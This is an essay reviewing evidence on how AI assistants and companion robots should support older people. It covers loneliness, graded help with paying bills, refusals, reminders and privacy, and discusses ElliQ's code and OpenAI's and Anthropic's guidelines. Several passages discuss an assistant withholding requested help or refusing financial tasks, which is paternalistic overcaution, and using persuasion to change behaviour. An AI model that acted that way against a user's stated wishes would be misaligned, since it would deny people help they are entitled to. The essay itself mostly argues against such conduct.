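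Age may also change what people want from companionship. Laura Carstensen theorised that people who feel their time is limited value emotionally meaningful relationships more and novelty less. If so, older people might gain less than students from texting a stranger. They might also lose more when a companion they have grown attached to changes or goes away.

Bereavement makes before-and-after results especially hard to interpret because grief often eases with time. A widow who gets a robot three months after the funeral may feel better a few months later even without it. Elicati could be right that ElliQ helped her through her grief, but only a comparison with similar people without the robot could separate its effect from that of time. Neither a chatbot nor a stranger could replace her husband of 65 years, though either might make her evenings easier.

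The evidence on isolation is slightly more direct. *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) reports a new analysis of the BOCCO emo trial, covering 67 people from both groups during their month with the robot. Participants were divided into three levels of contact with friends and family. Loneliness fell about 2.1 points more with each step down in contact (interval 0.04 to 4.3), so people in touch with friends and family less than once a week improved by roughly 4 points more than those in touch at least four times a week.

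This fits the idea that a companion helps most when people lack company. But the analysis did not compare people with and without the robot, so the most isolated might have improved anyway. In another of its results, the group that got the robot first improved less than the group that waited. The averages from the two papers imply the opposite, so there may be a labelling error. The student trial suggests that isolated people might have gained less if a language model, rather than human operators, had written the robot's replies.

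## What the evidence implies for designing AI assistants

Designers of AI assistants for older people have to decide how soon the assistant offers help, whether it accepts a refusal and what it tells the family. Trials so far haven't compared assistants that differ only in these respects and then measured what their users can do unaided. The case for each choice therefore rests on indirect evidence from studies of carers, robots, alarms and reminder apps, and is stronger for some choices than for others.

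### Goals and standing rules

An assistant should work towards goals its user has chosen. Nursing-home residents who had more say generally felt better, and most people in the VOICE-COG programme met goals they had picked, though the control group set none, so there was no comparison. This is reasonable evidence that choice improves mood, but very little evidence that it improves ability. The stronger reason for letting users choose is that someone whose assistant pursues other people's goals isn't directing her own life, even if she copes well.

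People may feel in control of a task without doing it themselves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 people to imagine four versions of a household robot and rate how much control, free will and responsibility they would feel with each. The table shows the ratings that the study's statistical model predicts, on a five-point scale.

| | The user decides how it works | Someone else decides |
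|---|---|---|
| The robot acts by itself | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| A person steers it remotely | 3.4 | 1.4 |

People lost less of their sense of control when the robot acted by itself than when a stranger or a manufacturer decided what it did. An AI assistant that follows standing rules the user has written, such as "pay the water bill if it's under £50, and ask me if it isn't", is the equivalent of a robot that acts by itself but whose user decides what it does.

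Participants' preferences also depended on risk. They mostly wanted a robot to act by itself when watering plants or fetching the post. They overwhelmingly preferred one they could steer when it was making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicines after surgery. They also wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot was helping than when a person was.

The participants were all aged 18 to 34, had little experience of robots and were rating imaginary ones. None of the tasks involved money. Wanting control of risky tasks also assumes that the user is the safest person to do them. Some participants gave lower ratings to the robot they would steer because they doubted they could control it well, and a woman who sometimes pays a bill twice might have the same doubt. Someone who writes a good rule for the water bill may still be unable to pay it herself two years later.

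The best objection to user-set goals is that they go out of date. A goal someone set while healthy may not suit them after a stroke, so the assistant should occasionally ask whether it still applies.

### The least help that works

The case for graded prompting comes mainly from studies of human help, such as the jigsaw experiment and Baltes's work with carers. COACH did no visible harm to residents' handwashing in two weeks. Graded prompts could plausibly preserve a skill better than full instructions do, but nobody has shown this.

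The main objection is that the software has to detect when someone is stuck. COACH often interrupted people who didn't need help. Detection is easier for an assistant that helps with bills, because the bank's records show whether a payment has gone through. The assistant still can't detect whether a woman who stopped halfway is confused or making tea, but if the bill isn't due until Friday, it can wait until the next day to find out.

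### Refusals and reminders

An assistant may suggest something its user doesn't want to do. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Five were residents, and the rest were carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders.

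All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses to go should have the last word. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell whether two more sentences would help. The residents' silence on persuasion is weak evidence that they didn't want it. If a third of the home's residents would have liked some encouragement, there would still be about a 13% chance (0.67⁵) that five picked at random included none of them.

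The walk back caused more disagreement. One resident wanted to return alone to avoid telling the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. A carer said safety came first for residents who couldn't judge the danger, and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards. Zhong and Schmiedel also cite earlier focus groups by Draper and Sorell, in which older people and carers put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

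One proposed compromise is for the robot to explain the benefits or negotiate, accept the resident's decision, and then tell staff, who can step in. This may only shift the pressure from the robot to a person, since a therapist may come to the resident's door minutes after she refuses. The therapist needs to know that the resident won't be coming to her session, but doesn't need a report of the conversation. The robot should also tell the resident that it will pass on her refusal.

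An assistant in someone's home could give its reason for a suggestion once, accept a refusal, and not raise the subject again that day. The best objection is that some people refuse because they are ill. A depressed man may turn down everything in the morning but welcome a walk in the afternoon, so good carers ask again later.

Reminders raise a similar conflict. An cites research in which many older people preferred agents that wait to be asked. Some liked unprompted exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. But an assistant that only waits is little use to people with memory loss, because a woman who has forgotten a bill can't ask for help with it. Reminders may also feel like orders to her if she has forgotten agreeing to them.

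Agreeing in advance on the subjects and hours for reminders would help. An older woman might let the assistant mention bills and hospital appointments, but not her weight, and nothing before ten. It could then begin with "you asked me to remind you". OpenAI offers the general public similar controls for its always-on agents, called dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts. The document describes these controls but doesn't show whether people are later happy with how they set them.

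### Relatives and friends

An assistant should adopt a relative's goal only if the user agrees to it. Nobody knows how often relatives take over a device, as William Anansi's daughter did with his tracker in the ATTILA study, but asking the user first takes little effort.

The objection is that a person may agree to a goal he doesn't want. A man may accept his daughter's plan for a daily walk because she pays for the assistant, or because he is afraid she will visit less if he refuses. The assistant could ask him again a month later, when she isn't there, and let him drop the goal without telling her. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to agree to anything as abstract as a goal, but he can still show that he dislikes what is happening.

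Designers also want assistants to encourage contact with other people. This is sensible because texting a stranger made students less lonely and texting a chatbot didn't. There is much less evidence that an assistant's encouragement increases such contact, and contact with friends and family barely changed in the Tokyo robot trial.

Encouragement to contact other people can also feel like rejection, as it did to one of the chatbot users Shi and colleagues interviewed. People would probably welcome an offer to ring their sister more at breakfast than at midnight.

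### Telling people what it is and who can see their data

An assistant should make clear that it is a machine. Berridge's survey is fairly good evidence that most healthy people would want this. The best objection is that repeated corrections might distress people with advanced dementia and do them no lasting good.

Who can access what residents tell the robot may matter more. The Swiss carers generally agreed that these conversations should stay confidential, except for information about physical and psychological conditions, which covers a lot of what a resident might want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask for consent when it detects that someone is unwell. All three relatives in the study objected to the robot having information about the resident's family, so other people also have an interest in what information an assistant holds.

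Better design can reduce some of these conflicts. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel describe, researchers asked carers and medical staff about a camera that would detect falls in an older person's bathroom. The medical staff wanted filming to stop when the person objected, while carers considered watching part of their job. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of people's joints without storing the camera's pictures.

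An assistant should also leave out personal details that a message doesn't need. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's guidance for its models. If a user tells ChatGPT in one conversation that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant, the message should not mention the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows about an older man's fall shouldn't mention it when he asks it to confirm Sunday lunch with his son.

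### Practice without the assistant, and life after it

If someone wants to keep a skill, the assistant should sometimes let them try without its help. The hip-robot trial shows how much a test with the device off can reveal, but it doesn't prove that regular testing prevents skill loss, except to the extent that each test is also practice.

The results are easy to misread. Suppose a woman can pay nine bills in ten unaided and has four a month. The chance that she misses at least one in a given month is:

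1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

So she would make a mistake in about a third of months even if she hadn't declined. A son who saw three missed bills might want to take over her bank account, and that risk is a strong objection to keeping such records. The records should belong to her, and the assistant shouldn't keep them if she doesn't care about the skill.

The evidence for planning a companion's withdrawal is weaker, because the residents in Schulz's study declined after their visitors stopped coming, but the Australian residents didn't decline after PARO was taken away. Losing a companion after living with it for a year is probably more like losing the visitors, so it seems sensible to give notice, reduce the companion's role gradually and arrange for someone to visit.

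An assistant that runs errands should leave a paper list of what it does and when. A list on the fridge is unlikely to upset anyone, whereas describing the end of the service to new users may worry people who would have coped well.

### Paying an electricity bill

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment gets an electricity bill due in two weeks. She has to notice it, check that it is genuine and about the right amount, pay it, and remember that she has done so. An assistant could help in at least six ways, from reminding her about the bill to paying it for her.

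| Kind of help | What the assistant does | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Mentions that some of the post needs attention | Works out what needs doing and does it |
| Reminder | Tells her the electricity bill is due on the 17th | Finds, checks and pays it |
| Next step | Asks how far she has got and suggests one step, such as looking at last month's bill | Carries out that step and the rest |
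| Full instructions | Talks her through the payment screen by screen | Enters the details and confirms |
| Prepared payment | Checks the bill and fills in the form | Reads it, then approves or rejects it |
| Payment under her rules | Pays, then tells her | Sets the rules and looks over the report |

She does less of the work in each successive row of the table, but she can still make the decision. The prepared payment is less safe than it looks because, after fifty correct forms, she may approve the next one without reading it. She would then get no practice from approving it and no protection against errors.

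If she wants to stay in practice, the assistant should begin with the cue and wait a couple of days before offering more help. It should start with the cue again the following month, unless cues rarely work for her. With her agreement, it could pay the bill on the 16th if she hasn't, so that she never incurs a penalty while practising. It could also leave one bill a month entirely to her, preferably one with no late fee.

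If she wants to be rid of the task, the assistant should go straight to paying under her rules. She might let it pay companies she already uses, up to a limit, and have it ask her about anyone new. It should mention once that she may get out of practice, and she should be able to take the task back. An describes a classification of AI roles that includes this kind of arrangement, where a task can pass back and forth between the person and the software.

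An assistant shouldn't decide that a user has dementia because she misses bills, which can also happen because of flu, grief or a redesigned banking website. It can tell her about the missed bills and offer to contact someone she chose earlier. After a diagnosis, she may need shorter prompts and faster help, and asking her to approve bills will protect her less if she can no longer judge whether they are right. Someone with legal authority may then have to set the limits, guided by what she said she wanted. She may still be able to make other decisions, such as how much to give her grandson for his birthday.

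### Is it paternalistic to hold back help?

A critic could say that an assistant is patronizing a 78-year-old if it asks how far she has got with a bill it could pay in two seconds. Disabled people have fought hard for help that follows their instructions, without having to prove that they tried first. The criticism is right if she has asked the assistant to pay and it holds back to help preserve her memory.

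Holding back help is different when the user has asked the assistant to do so, because the assistant is then serving her purposes, as a piano teacher does when a student asks him not to play the difficult bars for her. It is harder to decide what to do when a woman says in January that she wants to keep paying her own bills, then says "just pay it" in March. She may have changed her mind, or she may be tired. The assistant could pay that bill, then ask on a better day whether she still wants to pay her bills herself. Refusing would put her January wish ahead of her current one, based on a guess about which is more truly hers.

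The evidence doesn't justify overruling an older person who wants an AI assistant to pay her bills. Nobody has shown that having bills paid makes people lose the ability to do it themselves, although it is plausible.

Giving full help by default can also decide for people which skills they keep. If an assistant takes over all of a 78-year-old woman's bills from the first day without asking, she may never consider whether she wanted to keep doing them, and she might find it hard to regain the skill later. For tasks that people may care about doing themselves, it seems fairest for the assistant to ask at the start how much help they want. When a mistake would be serious, as with heart tablets, the assistant should make sure the task gets done and leave practice for safer tasks.

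### ElliQ's code of ethics

ElliQ's maker has published a code that covers many of these choices, and Berlinger and colleagues reproduce it in full. The two authors who work for the company wrote or contributed to the documents the paper analyses. The paper is therefore a useful account of what the company intends, but it doesn't test how the robot behaves.

The company behind ElliQ promises never to use the relationship to sell people more products, and to share their data only with explicit permission. Its developers discussed whether a carer who paid for the robot should have a claim on what it records, and they gave control to the user. ElliQ is also supposed not to mention medicines when guests are present, which would address the objection of the American residents who didn't want a companion "tattling" in front of the family.

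The code limits how often ElliQ can start a conversation each day to prevent over-reliance, but it gives no number and doesn't limit conversations that the user starts. Someone who talks to the robot all day because she can't bear the silence could become emotionally dependent on it without ElliQ exceeding its limit. The limit is worth having because it reduces nagging and stops the company from pursuing heavy use, but preventing dependence would also require noticing when a user stops seeing other people.

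In 2026 the company added a principle on persuasion. It acknowledges that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations, and concludes that the user's wishes should govern them "when possible", which leaves a lot of room for exceptions. The same principle describes the robot's power to "drive human behavior change". Using that power to get a user to walk more is harmless if she asked for the help, but less so if a clinic did.

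The code bans access to financial accounts even at the user's request, which is in tension with its opening promise that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making". The ban is still defensible because many ElliQ users live alone, and without it an intruder or a dishonest visitor might empty an account by talking to the robot. But managing money is one of the first things people with memory problems struggle with, and under the ban ElliQ could help the woman with the electricity bill only in ways that don't involve her account. A low spending limit, payments only to companies she already uses and a delay on unusual payments would protect her while letting her delegate more.

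### OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

Companies that make general-purpose assistants have to write one set of rules for all their users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) describes a new version of the company's guidance on how its models should behave, which now includes human agency as one of five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That description covers both deciding and doing, so it could support helping someone practise as well as following her instructions.

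The two can conflict, and OpenAI mostly resolves this in favour of the person's own decision. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not act as if she had already decided against sending it. By the same reasoning, an assistant could remind the woman that she wanted to practise, but it shouldn't refuse to pay the bill.

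Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Their reliance is no longer acceptable if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

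Both companies appeal to what people would want on reflection, but Anthropic seems to give its model a little more room to act on what it infers. Suppose the woman has never mentioned practice and takes longer over her bills each month. Under OpenAI's approach, the model should raise the subject and leave the decision to her, while under Anthropic's it might also start encouraging her to do more herself. A cautious model would probably ask first in either case, and it should, because the evidence on skill loss is too limited to conclude that having the model pay her bills is bad for her.

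Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. A woman whose wishes in January conflict with her wishes in March would make a better example than most.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new guidance, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Researchers could test both companies' models on the bill by giving them the same woman's history with different stated wishes and checking whether the help changes.

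### Which rules depend on frailty

Several of these choices suit users of any age. A 35-year-old also needs to choose her own goals, refuse a suggestion without having to argue, and know who can read her conversations. The person who wants to set goals for her may be an employer rather than a daughter, but her agreement matters just as much. Anyone who has relied on an assistant to handle paperwork for years needs a way to carry on if the company that runs it closes.

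Giving the least help that works is a poor default for most adults. Someone who needs a letter translated by noon wants the whole translation. Minimal help suits people of any age who are trying to learn or keep a skill. Losing a skill is more serious for frail older people because they may find it harder to recover. A healthy 35-year-old who has forgotten how to fill in a tax form can probably relearn it in an afternoon.

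Checks of unaided ability are also useful outside eldercare, for a different reason. An accountant who lets an assistant prepare the books has to be able to spot its mistakes. Practising without it now and then protects her clients, even if she doesn't mind losing the skill herself. The eldercare trials give no direct evidence on how often she would need to practise.

Other rules make sense mainly when someone's memory or judgement is failing. Most people would find it intrusive if an assistant paid an overdue bill unasked, contacted a relative after several mistakes or kept reminding them that it was a machine. Each of these could be helpful to a person with dementia, particularly if they had agreed to it beforehand. Age alone is a bad way to decide who gets these safeguards, since many 80-year-olds manage their money well. An assistant could offer them to everyone and let people choose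 them before they are needed.
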